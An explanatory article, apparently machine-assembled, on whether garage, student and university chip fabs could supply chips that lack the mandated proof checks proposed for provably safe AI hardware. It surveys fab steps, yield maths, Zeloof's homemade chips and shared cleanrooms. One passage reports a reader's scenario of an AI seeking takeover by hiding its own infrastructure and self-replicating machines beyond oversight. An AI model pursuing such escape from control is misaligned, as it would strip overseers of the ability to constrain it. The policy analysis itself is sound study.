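# Small-Scale and Clandestine Chip Fabrication: What Is Feasible and What Could Be Detected

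## How chips are made, and why an unregulated source would matter

Small-scale chip fabrication means making integrated circuits outside the large commercial factories that supply almost all of the world's chips. In clandestine fabrication, the operator hides the factory or its output from people who would inspect it. A fab is any factory or laboratory that makes integrated circuits, from a university cleanroom to a plant costing billions of dollars.

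Small-scale and clandestine chip fabrication matters to AI safety because some researchers want rules requiring chips to contain a check that must pass before the chip runs a program or moves a machine. This mandated check protects people only if chips without it are hard to get. The regulated supply consists of chips from makers who must build in the check and account for what they produce. An unregulated source is any way of getting working chips without the check, legal or not, such as a drawer of old processors or a factory in a country that never adopted the rule.

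### The proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, worry that an AI more capable than its makers will get around any obstacle that only makes harm difficult. They want to use mathematical proof to make harm impossible, since even the most capable AI cannot prove a false theorem. Although proofs are hard to find, they are easy to check, and the checker for one proof language, Metamath, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and the program runs only if a small trusted checker, which the AI did not write, verifies the proof.

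The scheme has several parts. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks an action against such a specification before allowing it. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device controlled by a provable contract, such as a lock that opens only for the right key, an aircraft that cannot fly into a building, or a GPU that cannot run code without a proof. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train and run most large AI models.) Provable meta-contracts set the rules for changing other contracts, for instance by a vote.

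Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it by drone. Their scheme would block the plan at every stage. The design software would not release a dangerous design, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. GPUs in data centres would also run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and chip plants would not sell GPUs that lacked provable safety checks.

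That last barrier extends a computer-security idea to manufacturing. The two authors rank GPUs, GPU factories and their supply chains next after nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories as priorities for protection, and they expect control of this sector to give society a way to limit the pace of frontier AI. They would place a "GPU creator" under provable contracts, as they would a DNA synthesiser or a military drone. They also describe a GPU, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre, that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working, so a regulator could stop an AI system by withholding them.

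Tegmark (2023) added in a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that developing artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling a drug without known rates of side effects is. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, later placed provably safe AI in a wider family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Nobody has built the hardware. Some ingredients exist. Apple's chips have protected areas for keys, and some devices erase their keys when someone tampers with them. But Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal framework for compliant hardware among their open research problems. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later account of the programme, Goldhaber and Omohundro expect replacing the world's insecure hardware to be a much larger project than replacing its software.

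### The objection

Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the proof would cover only chips that carry the check, not chips from elsewhere that lack it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantee to a law of physics, but unlike a physical law, a mandated check applies only where someone has installed it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that formal proof is unlikely to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because the physical world has no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. A reader raised a different objection in the comments: an AI trying to take over could avoid the protected infrastructure altogether. It could set up its own in a hidden place, underground or off the planet, and have self-replicating machines build whatever it needed.

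In the replies, which appear to be his, Omohundro concedes that the problem of a hiding AI is "potentially huge" and says that his designs for a safe end state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He suggests that networks of sensors might help if each could prove to all parties that it reports only a specified kind of event, but adds that he does not yet understand the dynamics very well. A comment elsewhere in the thread concedes that tight controls on GPUs would make the world safer but says it is too late for them, since a language model with 8 billion parameters already runs on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

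A person with an old graphics card already has an unregulated source of chips, so none of this requires a rogue AI with its own mine and factory. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge in the original paper that people with bad intentions can run open AI models on whatever hardware they can find.

One answer is to move the check to the point where a model acts. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, accepts that people with free access to untracked computers can run and modify any model they like, but argues that harm generally comes from a model's actions and seldom from running it. The check can therefore be placed at the cloud provider, the social media site, the drone or the laboratory machine. An AI on an unregulated processor could then run any computation, but a protected DNA synthesiser would still require a proof before making anything.

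This answer is good but incomplete, and it changes which chips matter. If the barrier is in the synthesiser, the attractive target is the small controller chip that runs it. Someone who could replace that chip, or build a comparable machine around an ordinary chip, would get past the barrier without owning a GPU. A check in the synthesiser also does not slow the training of more capable models, and slowing it was one of the original reasons for controlling GPUs.

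How much damage a leak does depends on what the scheme has to achieve. If it must guarantee that no dangerous program ever runs anywhere, a single unregulated chip that is powerful enough would defeat it. If it only has to slow frontier AI, or keep the most capable systems under supervision, a small leak may be tolerable, and what matters is how many unregulated chips there are. Omohundro has also written of placing "absolute limits" on the world's total computing, which would leave little room for leaks. Whether a scheme can meet any of these goals therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to make a chip.

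### From sand to chip

Chip manufacturers melt sand, extract pure silicon and draw it into a cylinder up to 30 cm across, according to *How are microchips made?*, an introduction by the Belgian research centre imec. They slice the cylinder into thin discs called wafers, and each chip later cut from a wafer is called a die. Manufacturers use silicon because it is a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity under some conditions and blocks it under others. This makes it possible to build transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up every digital circuit.

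The fab first covers the wafer with an insulating film of silicon dioxide, usually called the oxide. It can heat the wafer in oxygen or steam until the surface turns to oxide, or let gases react and deposit the oxide on the wafer.

The next step is lithography, which prints the pattern onto the wafer. Workers or machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In an industrial machine, lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern on its way to the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the last, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. With the more common "positive" resist, the areas exposed to light become soluble and wash away.

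The size of the smallest printable detail depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an article for the Dutch lithography company ASML, gives wavelengths from 365 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) for simpler chips down to 13.5 nanometres for the finest details.

The fab etches the printed pattern into the film with liquid chemicals or reactive gases, which eat into the film wherever the resist is gone. The remaining resist protects the rest. The fab then dopes the silicon, adding impurities to chosen areas to change how it conducts, usually by firing electrically charged atoms into the wafer. Some impurities give the silicon extra negative charge carriers and others give it extra positive ones, and a transistor needs regions of both kinds side by side. Finally, the fab strips off the leftover resist.

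Deposition adds new insulating or conducting films on top. To make the wiring, the fab vaporises a metal such as aluminium in a vacuum and lets it condense on the wafer, then uses lithography and etching again to cut the film into wires that join the transistors into circuits. After the last layer is done, the fab tests the dies to find which ones work. A diamond saw cuts the wafer apart, and each working die goes into a package that protects it and connects it to external circuits.

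Each pass of printing and etching makes one pattern in one layer. Even a simple transistor needs several patterns, which set where the impurities go, where the switching electrode sits, and where the metal reaches down through the oxide. Wiring adds more passes. Wires on the same level cannot cross without touching, so a complicated circuit needs many levels of metal, separated by insulation and joined by vertical connections. In the most advanced chips, some details are too close together to print in a single exposure, so the fab splits one layer's pattern over two or four rounds.

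The number of steps depends on what is counted. Li gives dozens of layers and thousands of steps over more than three months, while imec says the cycle from deposition to doping repeats hundreds of times. *Microelectronic Processing and Fabrication*, a teaching page from APlusPhysics, gives more than 400 processing steps for a state-of-the-art device and a factory cost of more than $5 billion, including about $4 billion for equipment. It also notes that the same equipment performs many different steps. A laboratory in no hurry can therefore send a wafer back to the same furnace and printer many times. For that laboratory, a longer recipe mainly adds time and chances for error rather than machines. Each new pattern must line up with those beneath it, and a speck of dust at any stage can ruin a die.

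### Nodes, density and yield

Engineers sort manufacturing generations by process node, a label such as 130 nm or 7 nm. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but in recent generations it does not measure any single feature, and a "7 nm" chip need not contain anything 7 nanometres wide. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better guide. Halving the width and spacing of all features in both directions fits four times as many transistors in the same area. According to Li, the A16 chip that Apple designed for its phones holds 16 billion transistors and performs 17 trillion operations per second.

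Printing small features is only part of the job, because the dies also have to work. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that do. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. It follows from assuming that defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other, and that a single one kills a die. A die of area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is exp(−A × D).

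Defects reduce the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones. Suppose a fab leaves one fatal defect per square centimetre. For a simple controller chip with an area of 0.1 cm², the yield is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. For a large AI processor of 8 cm², it is exp(−8), or about one die in 3,000. A standard 300 mm wafer holds fewer than ninety dies of that size, so the fab would have to process more than thirty wafers for each working processor. Cutting the defect density to a tenth would raise the large chip's yield to about 45%. Every additional layer adds defects, so a process with more layers needs cleaner steps to reach the same defect density.

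The formula is rough. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies escape them than the formula predicts. Designers can also include spare circuits, or switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. But the formula leaves out mistakes that spoil a whole wafer at once, such as a misaligned layer or the wrong dose of impurities, and in a new or amateur fab these may well matter more than dust.

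### Small, unregulated and clandestine

"Small," "unregulated" and "clandestine" describe different things about a fab, though people often use them interchangeably. A small fab can make only a limited number of chips, an unregulated fab makes chips without the mandated check, and the operator of a clandestine fab hides it or some of its output.

A chip source can have one of these properties without the others. A university laboratory that publishes its methods is small and entirely open, and whether its chips are unregulated depends on whether the law exempts it. A state that rejects the rule could openly run enormous plants and sell chips without the check, lawfully under its own laws. A large, licensed company could build the check into every chip it declares while secretly running a few undeclared wafers, which would make it partly clandestine. A second-hand chip made before the rule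 is unregulated even if no fab is running.

The distinction matters because each property calls for a different remedy. Some proposals would send inspectors to look for hidden fabs, but inspectors can do nothing about a government that openly declines to take part, or about a box of old processors. A low licensing threshold might cover small laboratories and still miss a large plant on a military site.

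### Who wants the chip, and for what

Individuals, organisations and states might each look for an unregulated source of chips. An individual has savings, spare time and perhaps a few friends with useful skills. An organisation, such as a company, university or criminal group, can hire specialists and buy equipment directly or through others. A state can pay for decades of failed attempts, direct its industries, keep inspectors out and set its own laws. The hidden AI described in the comment thread would need the same tools, materials and skill, unless robots could already build and run a chip plant on their own.

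The chip might have one of three uses. It might control a device by reading sensors and switching motors or valves, and a single working chip can be enough for that. It might run a trained AI model, which requires enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to give answers while they are still useful. Or it might be one of the many thousands of processors that train a frontier model together over weeks or months. The amount of computing these uses require differs by many orders of magnitude, and different things can go wrong with each. Someone who needs one controller can throw away a hundred failed chips, but someone who needs ten thousand matching processors has to consider yield, fast connections between chips and the electricity bill.

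Each job also threatens a different part of the scheme. An unregulated controller undermines a check inside a machine such as a DNA synthesiser, and an unregulated processor running a model undermines the rule that data-centre GPUs execute only certified programs. Unregulated training would undermine the hope of limiting the pace of frontier AI. Whether an unregulated source is a practical danger therefore depends on the actor and the job, and evidence about one pairing may not apply to another. For example, a hobbyist's working circuit is no evidence that a company could train a large model in secret, and a state's difficulty making AI processors would not stop a person from replacing the controller in a pump.

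## Chips made in a garage: Sam Zeloof's Z1 and Z2 and the company that followed

Sam Zeloof was a 17-year-old high school student when he started making chips at his family's home near Flemington, New Jersey, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits*. He learned from old books and patents, because newer books describe processes that need very expensive equipment. He also watched videos by Jeri Ellsworth, who had made transistors at home a few years earlier and wired them into logic gates by hand with conductive epoxy. The chips Zeloof went on to make are a fair measure of what one person can do in a garage in their spare time.

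### Six transistors, then a hundred

Zeloof writes in *Second IC :)* that his first chip, the Z1 of 2018, was an amplifier with six transistors. In each transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate switches a current between two doped regions, the source and the drain. The Z1's gates were about 175 micrometres long (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre), roughly twice the thickness of a human hair. Zeloof made the chip using four patterns and 66 steps, and a full run took about 12 hours.

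Zeloof estimated the yield at up to 80% for features that large. Transistors made on the same day could behave very differently. Their aluminium gates needed more than 10 volts to switch, so the guitar distortion pedal and blinking light he built with them ran on one or two 9-volt batteries. By July 2019 he had shortened the gate to about 4.5 µm, which he compares to the state of the art in about 1975.

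Zeloof made the Z2 in 2021, during his last year of college. It has 100 transistors in a ten-by-ten grid, with 10 µm gates of polysilicon, which is silicon made up of many small crystals. Changing the gate material made the transistors much better. They switch in under 10 nanoseconds and at 1.1 volts, which suits the 2.5-volt and 3.3-volt signals of ordinary electronics. A transistor carries about 4 million times as much current when on as when off. When off, it leaks 932 trillionths of an ampere, although ordinary room light raises this about a hundredfold.

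Zeloof concluded that a person can make "really good transistors with impure chemicals, no cleanroom, and homemade equipment," though with some loss of yield and consistency. His measurements support this claim for single transistors, but they are not evidence that he could make a computer. The Z2 is a test pattern that he drew in Photoshop, and it has no circuits that compute or store a program. The ten transistors in each column share one gate connection, and those in each row are connected in series, because separate contacts for every transistor would have been too small for his probes.

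### The "1,200-transistor chip"

The Z2 has 100 transistors, as Knight correctly reports in *This college student made his own processor in a home garage*, but press coverage often credits it with 1,200. Tom's Hardware's *DIY Silicon* (2021) gives that figure for a single chip, and Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, repeated it on its website from a Wired article. The number comes from the printed pattern, which contains twelve copies of the 100-transistor array, according to *Etching PCBs Sam Zeloof Steps It Up a Notch*. Zeloof counts each array as a separate chip, but he contributed to the confusion by writing that he had made 1,200 transistors on the same piece of silicon and comparing that with Intel's first processor, the 4004.

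One bad transistor can ruin an entire circuit of 1,200 connected transistors, but if the transistors are divided into twelve separate arrays, it ruins only one array. Twelve arrays on one piece of silicon are therefore no evidence that their maker could produce a working circuit of 1,200 transistors.

### What the yield implies for a real processor

Zeloof made 15 Z2 chips. He knew of at least one that worked completely and at least two that were "mostly functional," meaning that about 80% of their transistors worked. He had no proper yield data, and he found testing each chip very tedious. (Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) has twelve chips instead of 15, perhaps because of the twelve arrays in the pattern.)

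These numbers allow a rough estimate for the Intel 4004, which had 2,300 transistors by Knight's count and 2,200 by Zeloof's. Suppose that exactly one array in 15 works, that every transistor has the same chance p of working, and that faults strike independently. An array works only if all 100 of its transistors do, so

p¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, which gives p ≈ 0.973.

About 2.7% of the transistors fail, which sounds tolerable. But a 4004 has as many transistors as 23 of these arrays, and all of them have to work at once:

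p²³⁰⁰ = (1/15)²³ ≈ 10⁻²⁷.

Zeloof would get one complete processor in about 10²⁷ tries. To reach a 10% yield, he would have to cut the failure rate 27-fold, to about 0.1%. About nine in ten Z2 arrays would then be perfect.

The Z1's 80% yield on six transistors corresponds to a failure rate of about 3.7% per transistor. Zeloof made the gates much smaller on the Z2 without making individual transistors less reliable, judging by the rough figures for the two chips, but he did not come near a 27-fold improvement.

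The data are too weak to support the exact number. Zeloof reported "at least" one working chip, so there may have been more. Even exactly one success in 15 tries is compatible with a true yield between about 0.2% and 32%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across that range, the chance of a complete 4004 is between about 10⁻⁶⁴ and 10⁻¹¹.

The assumption that faults are independent is also almost certainly wrong. At a failure rate of 2.7%, an array should have two or three dead transistors, and one with twenty would be extremely unlikely. Zeloof found at least two such arrays in a batch of 15. Faults evidently cluster, as they do in industrial fabs, so the estimate is too pessimistic for large circuits. In the extreme case, where every patch of silicon is either perfect or ruined, a large chip would be as likely to work as a small one. Fifteen chips are too few to show how close Zeloof's process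 was to that extreme.

The odds also depend on whether faults scale with the number of transistors or with area. The yield formula in the previous section uses area, and a yield of one in 15 on the Z2's 2.4 mm² die means more than 100 fatal defects per square centimetre. Zeloof spread his transistors out to make room for his probes, and a real processor would pack them more tightly. If only area counted, a 2,300-transistor chip with five times the area of a Z2 would work about once in 760,000 tries. That is far better than the one in 10²⁷ from counting transistors, but still hopeless for someone who tests chips by hand. The fault Zeloof saw most often was a short circuit from the source or drain into the silicon underneath. This seems more like a problem with how the transistors formed than with stray dust, so counting transistors is probably more accurate.

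A patient builder could get around this by making small circuits, testing them, throwing out the bad ones and wiring the good ones together on a board. At one success in 15, collecting 23 good arrays would take about 345 attempts, compared with about 10²⁷ to get all 23 right at once. The result would be big, slow and laborious to assemble. But someone willing to wire up thousands of transistors could buy them individually from an electronics shop and would not need to make them in a garage. A mandated check that tests programs would not work on these transistors, because a single transistor runs no program. Home fabrication would give such a person something new only once it could reliably put thousands of transistors on one chip, and Zeloof's published results fall well short of that.

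### What the garage took from industry

For the Z2, Zeloof found a lot of 25 200-mm wafers on eBay for $45. A factory had already coated them with about 10 nanometres of oxide, the insulator under the gate, and 300 nanometres of polysilicon on top. Zeloof calls the oxide the most fragile layer in the chip and the one that needs the most care. The polysilicon had kept it clean, so he could drop the most aggressive cleaning chemicals from his process. He also avoided silane, the toxic and explosive gas that fabs normally use to deposit polysilicon.

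This shortcut kept Zeloof from growing the thick oxide that normally separates transistors, because that takes a long time at high temperature and the heat would have consumed his polysilicon. He used hardened photoresist as an insulator instead and added an extra patterning step. The process makes only one of the two complementary kinds of transistor that modern logic chips combine to save power (a combination known as CMOS). Zeloof wanted to change the process to make both, and he thought that depositing his own polysilicon with the help of a laser would be the better long-term solution.

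Zeloof could make chips without the coated wafers, though less well. For the Z1 he bought bare silicon wafers and grew the oxide himself in a furnace filled with steam. One of his oxide layers, 25 nanometres thick, withstood up to 21.7 volts, which he considered decent quality. He still relied on a factory for the silicon crystal. But controlling wafer sales would be a poor way to stop a hobbyist, because a single purchase can last so long. By area alone, the $45 lot has room for more than 300,000 chips the size of the Z2, and Zeloof described it as essentially a lifetime supply.

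Zeloof used a mix of second-hand, donated and homemade equipment. He built his projection printer around an old Nikon microscope, and it projects patterns directly from a computer, without a mask. He used his electron microscope to inspect chips and modified it to write patterns with its beam. A well-wisher gave him a wire bonder, the machine that attaches hair-thin wires to a finished chip. He avoided buying new industrial equipment this way, but engineers in industry had designed most of the difficult parts.

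Photoresist was the one important chemical that Zeloof could not simply buy. He got the others from supermarkets and online shops. Modern photoresist can cost more than $8,000 a gallon, and he reports that no real supplier will ship even a sample to an individual or a home address. He advised other hobbyists to make friends in an industrial or academic laboratory.

The suppliers' refusal shows that an industry's customary practice can obstruct a lone amateur, even if nobody designed it as a safeguard against unregulated chips. But an amateur can easily get around it with help from a friend who has access to a laboratory, and a company or university can order photoresist as usual. Zeloof also spent about two weeks trying to make a 1950s photoresist at home. He made test films that took an image, and published the project as incomplete.

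### From the garage to Fab2

Zeloof has spent most of the time since the Z2 at Atomic Semi. He founded the company in 2022 with Jim Keller, a well-known chip architect, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. Atomic Semi reportedly raised $15 million in 2023 at a valuation of about $100 million, in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund.

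In an early job advert, *Mechanical Engineer*, Atomic Semi proposed to build a small, fast fab with existing technology and "a few simplifications," and to make the tools itself. By July 2026 it had renamed itself Fab2, moved its headquarters to Austin, Texas, and adopted the larger aim of mass-producing small fabs in a factory it calls a "fab fab," according to *Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production* (Chang, 2026). Fab2 designs its own pumps, valves, gas lines, vacuum chambers and lithography machines, and offers browser-based design software called Studio. Its fabs would pattern pieces of silicon much smaller than a standard wafer and turn out a prototype within hours. They would write the patterns with an electron beam, which is too slow for mass-producing chips.

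If the company succeeds, it would make chip fabrication easier for individuals and small organisations than anything Zeloof did in the garage. Buyers would get a complete set of tools that work together, and would need less of the skill that Zeloof spent years acquiring. The tools would also come from outside the established equipment makers, whose sales are the obvious ones for a government to monitor.

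On the other hand, a single company that builds every machine in its fabs is a convenient place to apply a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro already want provable contracts on GPU factories. If a small fab takes its designs through the maker's software, that software might block any processor without the mandated check. This would work only if the owner could not alter the machine or feed it designs by another route, and the people most interested in buying a small fab may be good at getting around such controls.

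It is hard to tell how close Fab2 is to selling anything. Tom's Hardware lists three sites: a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin for research and production, a 30,000-square-foot "fab fab" in Lockhart, about 30 miles south, and the original 25,000-square-foot workshop in San Francisco. It cites a count of about 84 employees in May 2026.

The Austin American-Statesman found no state record of the 120,000-square-foot facility that Zeloof had announced, according to *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The newspaper did find plans to convert part of a warehouse for about $3.9 million, with 6,000 square feet in a first phase and 7,555 in a second, due in February 2027. The two phases total about 11% of the announced area. A spokesman for Austin's economic development office knew nothing of the larger facility. The head of Lockhart's economic development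 corporation said that Fab2 had no plant there and had never contacted her office.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the first phase as "Atomic Semi 1.0", a conversion of 6,000 square feet of offices into research space between June and August 2026, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million. Such an entry covers the space under renovation, and a tenant may rent much more. The records therefore do not disprove the company's figures, but they do not support the idea that a large factory is already running.

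Zeloof reports no transistor anywhere near the roughly 300-nanometre feature size that Tom's Hardware credits him with when it presents his garage work as the proof of the concept. The shortest gate he describes, from 2019, is 4.5 µm long, fifteen times that size, and the smallest test features on the Z1 were 2 µm. He mentions 300 nanometres twice, as the thickness of the polysilicon on his bought wafers and as the approximate thickness of the metal on a test chip. A layer's thickness depends on how much material someone deposits, not on how finely they can print. He also gives his printer a theoretical resolution below 250 nanometres, but that is the limit of its optics. To make a transistor that small, he would also have had to align, etch and dope several layers with matching precision.

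Tom's Hardware doesn't mention a working chip from the company, a yield figure or a fab delivered to a customer. Fab2 has money, staff and equipment that Zeloof lacked in the garage, and it may well have surpassed the Z2 long ago. The most informative figures it could publish are how many chips with a few thousand connected transistors it has printed and how many of them worked.

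## University cleanrooms and student-built fabs

Universities make chips in professional cleanrooms that many researchers share and, more recently, in workshops that students equip themselves. The best documented of these workshops is the Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which students started in January 2023. *HackerFab* (2023), a slide talk by the founders, puts the laboratory at $70,000 and 600 square feet. The founders wanted students to get hands-on practice without million-dollar machines that nobody may alter, and they planned to publish their designs so that other institutions could open chapters. Students had working transistors within one semester, according to *Hacker Fab*, a webinar notice from ECEDHA, an association of engineering department heads. Carnegie Mellon now runs the laboratory as two courses.

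### A $3,000 printer

The main machine is a stepper, a lithography tool that prints one small patch, moves the sample and prints the next. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that anybody can build from about $3,000 of parts. Zeloof prototyped the first concepts for it.

The stepper is a modified video projector. A Texas Instruments board forms an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a chip of tiny movable mirrors. The students replace the projector's blue light with a near-ultraviolet one and pass the image through a microscope lens, which shrinks it to 1.04 by 0.58 mm. Like Zeloof's printer, the machine needs no mask. The operator lines up the pattern using a camera that views the chip through the same lens, under red light, which does not expose the resist. The projector board is often out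 of stock, but the team has found another model that works.

The wavelength of the light, λ, and the numerical aperture of the lens, NA (a measure of how wide a cone of light it accepts), set the finest detail the optics can resolve:

0.61 × λ / NA = 0.61 × 410 nm / 0.25 ≈ 1 µm

In practice, the students print details of 2 µm.

They have more trouble placing one layer on top of another. The sub-micron precision mentioned in the paper's abstract refers to how finely the motors can move the sample. In 652 test moves, repeated moves agreed to within a few hundred nanometres, but the distance travelled was wrong by roughly 2% to 9% on moves of 50 µm or more, so a 250 µm move could miss by 5 to 22 µm. The software corrects for this with an image-recognition model that finds alignment marks on the chip, although the model misses about 15% of them. Gonzalez and colleagues report an overall alignment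 accuracy of 5 µm. A commercial maskless tool that costs at least $100,000 aligns to 0.5 µm.

The Carnegie Mellon students have used the stepper to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with gates as short as 5 µm. Zeloof had already reached about 4.5 µm by himself in 2019. Other researchers had also built a projector-based printer with 2 µm resolution for about the same price, but the Hacker Fab has made its printer easier to copy by adding free instructions, a parts list and software. Teams at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine have built their own copies. According to *Waterloo Hacker Fab*, the Canadian team's goal is to make chips with 10 µm gates in 24 hours.

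The team does not report a yield or a circuit that computes anything. Its transistors are all NMOS, one of two complementary kinds, and the team hopes to make both eventually. The $3,000 covers only the printer, and a working fab also needs furnaces and equipment for depositing and etching films.

### Eleven days per layer

Each exposure takes 8 seconds and covers about 0.60 mm². The largest sample the stepper accepts is 1 cm square, or 100 mm², so one layer takes

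100 / 0.603 ≈ 166 exposures, and 166 × 8 seconds ≈ 22 minutes.

A standard 300 mm wafer would not fit in the machine. If it did, its area of about 70,700 mm² would take 117,000 exposures, or about 11 days per layer, not counting the time for moving, focusing and aligning. At that rate, chips with 40 printed layers would take more than a year. An industrial machine prints a layer on a wafer of this size in well under a minute.

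This method is too slow to supply a data centre, but the speed hardly matters to someone who wants a single controller. If each transistor and its wiring take up a square 50 µm across, which leaves room for a 5 µm gate and generous margins for misalignment, about 240 transistors fit in one exposure. A processor with 2,300 transistors, as many as the Intel 4004, would need ten exposures per layer, which would take 80 seconds. A 1 cm sample would have room for about 17 such processors.

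Joining the ten patches on every layer is harder. The stepper's software can stitch patches together automatically on the first layer, but the team has not finished extending this to later layers. Every transistor also has to work, and without yield data it is impossible to tell how close the students are to that. This machine cannot make a large AI processor, since the 8 cm² die in the earlier yield example has eight times the area of the machine's largest sample.

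### Shared cleanrooms

Professional university cleanrooms have much better tools. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has supported such shared facilities since 1977 and created the latest network, the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI), in 2015. In its last full reporting year, which ended in September 2025, NNCI (2026) counted 71 facilities and more than 2,200 tools across 16 sites and their partners. That year, 15,263 people used them for about 1.2 million hours.

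About a quarter of the users came from outside the host institutions, and more than 2,100 of those worked in industry. The outside users included people from 616 small companies, 210 large ones and 42 foreign institutions. *Shared Tools, National Influence* (2026), published by Georgia Tech, which coordinated the network, describes a service for everyone from large universities to someone who "simply has an idea worth pursuing." Access is fairly cheap. Outside users paid $23.6 million for about 272,000 hours, or $87 an hour, which is about $6,000 per person for the year.

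Much of this work has nothing to do with chips. The 71 facilities include electron microscopy laboratories and a centre for biofilm engineering. At the Texas site, 16% of users worked in electronics, and at the Virginia Tech site, which specialises in earth and environmental science, fewer than 2% did. University tools also tend to handle smaller wafers than commercial tools do, with many taking 100 or 150 mm wafers and some taking 200 mm. A 150 mm wafer has a quarter the area of a 300 mm one, and researchers usually process only a few at a time.

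Even so, a single 150 mm wafer has room for about 1,700 dies of 0.1 cm², the size of the simple controller in the earlier yield example. At a yield of just 1%, it would supply 17 working chips. A shared cleanroom could therefore be a useful source of controllers if its users have a process that can make a whole processor.

NNCI officially ended in August 2025, though most of its sites kept operating. Thirteen sites have extensions to spend their remaining grant money, and the other three had their grants terminated early. The federal listing for the successor programme, *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)* (2026), gives an application deadline of 14 May 2026 and lists 16 expected awards and $100 million in expected funding. In the call for proposals, NSF wants sites to publish their prices and charge outside academic users the same fees as their own academic users.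 American policy is therefore moving towards easier access, whatever happens to proposals for restricting chips.

NSF could make the mandated check a condition of its grants, but its money may not give it much leverage. It spent about $165 million on NNCI over ten years, an average of $16.5 million a year, while users paid $56.6 million in fees in the last year. A cleanroom with enough paying customers might give up the grant and keep its own rules, so a condition written into law would be more dependable.

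An American law would also not cover similar cleanrooms abroad. In 2025, NNCI formed a consortium called Global Nanolab with EuroNanoLab, a network of European academic cleanrooms; Japan's Advanced Research Infrastructure for Materials and Nanotechnology; and networks in Australia and Canada. The members have created a shared page of training materials and connected their specialists in lithography, etching and deposition. The consortium could help spread a common rule, but it could also help people learn the same skills in a country that has no such rule.

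### Processors from academic laboratories

Researchers have used academic processes to make complete processors, mostly to test materials that might replace silicon. In 2019, a team led by Max Shulaker at MIT built RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors, and used it to run a program that printed a greeting. Some nanotubes behave like metal wires and never switch off, so the team chose combinations of logic gates that tolerate them. This cut the required purity of the nanotubes from 99.999999% to about 99.99%.

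In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors, made from a three-atom-thick layer of molybdenum disulphide. It runs at 1 kHz. The same year, a group at Pennsylvania State University made a computer from two similarly thin materials, one for n-type transistors and one for p-type. The group made more than 1,000 transistors of each kind. The computer runs at up to 25 kHz but can carry out only one type of instruction.

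The Fudan team reported that 99.77% of its test inverters worked. An inverter is one of the simplest logic circuits and here has two transistors, so about 0.12% of transistors failed. That is more than 20 times better than the rough figure for Zeloof's Z2. If faults were independent, a chip with the 4004's 2,300 transistors would work about one time in 14. But the Fudan processor itself, with 5,900 transistors, would work only about once in 900 tries:

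0.9977²⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0011

Faults tend to cluster, so the real odds were probably better. The figure still explains why a laboratory can report an excellent yield for its simplest circuits yet struggle to make a second working processor.

These processors are very slow. Fudan's handles a 32-bit number one bit at a time, so it does only about 30 additions a second. This might be enough to open a valve when a tank is full. A language model with 8 billion parameters, like the one that runs on a Raspberry Pi, needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word fragment. Fudan's processor would need about 17 years per fragment, even if it had enough memory to hold the model and could multiply as quickly as it adds.

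The new materials account for much of this, so a good university cleanroom may be able to do more with silicon than the three machines suggest. Academics have little reason to find out, since they can order a far better silicon processor from a commercial plant. But specialist teams built all three machines, and each team needed only one good chip to publish, so these results don't show that an outside user could make a processor from their own design in such a cleanroom.

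Academic processes also rely on industry. The Fudan team said that about 70% of its steps could use established methods from silicon production lines. Shulaker's group later moved its nanotube process into commercial plants run by Analog Devices and SkyWater. In September 2026, NSF launched a programme to close the gap between laboratory results with such materials and commercial production, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Program Targets Low-Dimensional Chip Tech Scale-Up*.

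### What the cleanrooms record

Campus fabs do not appear to offer meaningful production capacity, because student workshops make single transistors and the best academic teams make a few slow processors. They do, however, operate partly outside anyone's oversight.

Shared cleanrooms keep close track of their users, which would make covert work there awkward. New users typically attend an orientation, and staff trained more than 5,100 new users in the last reporting year. The sites record who came each month, what type of institution they belonged to, how many hours they spent and what they paid.

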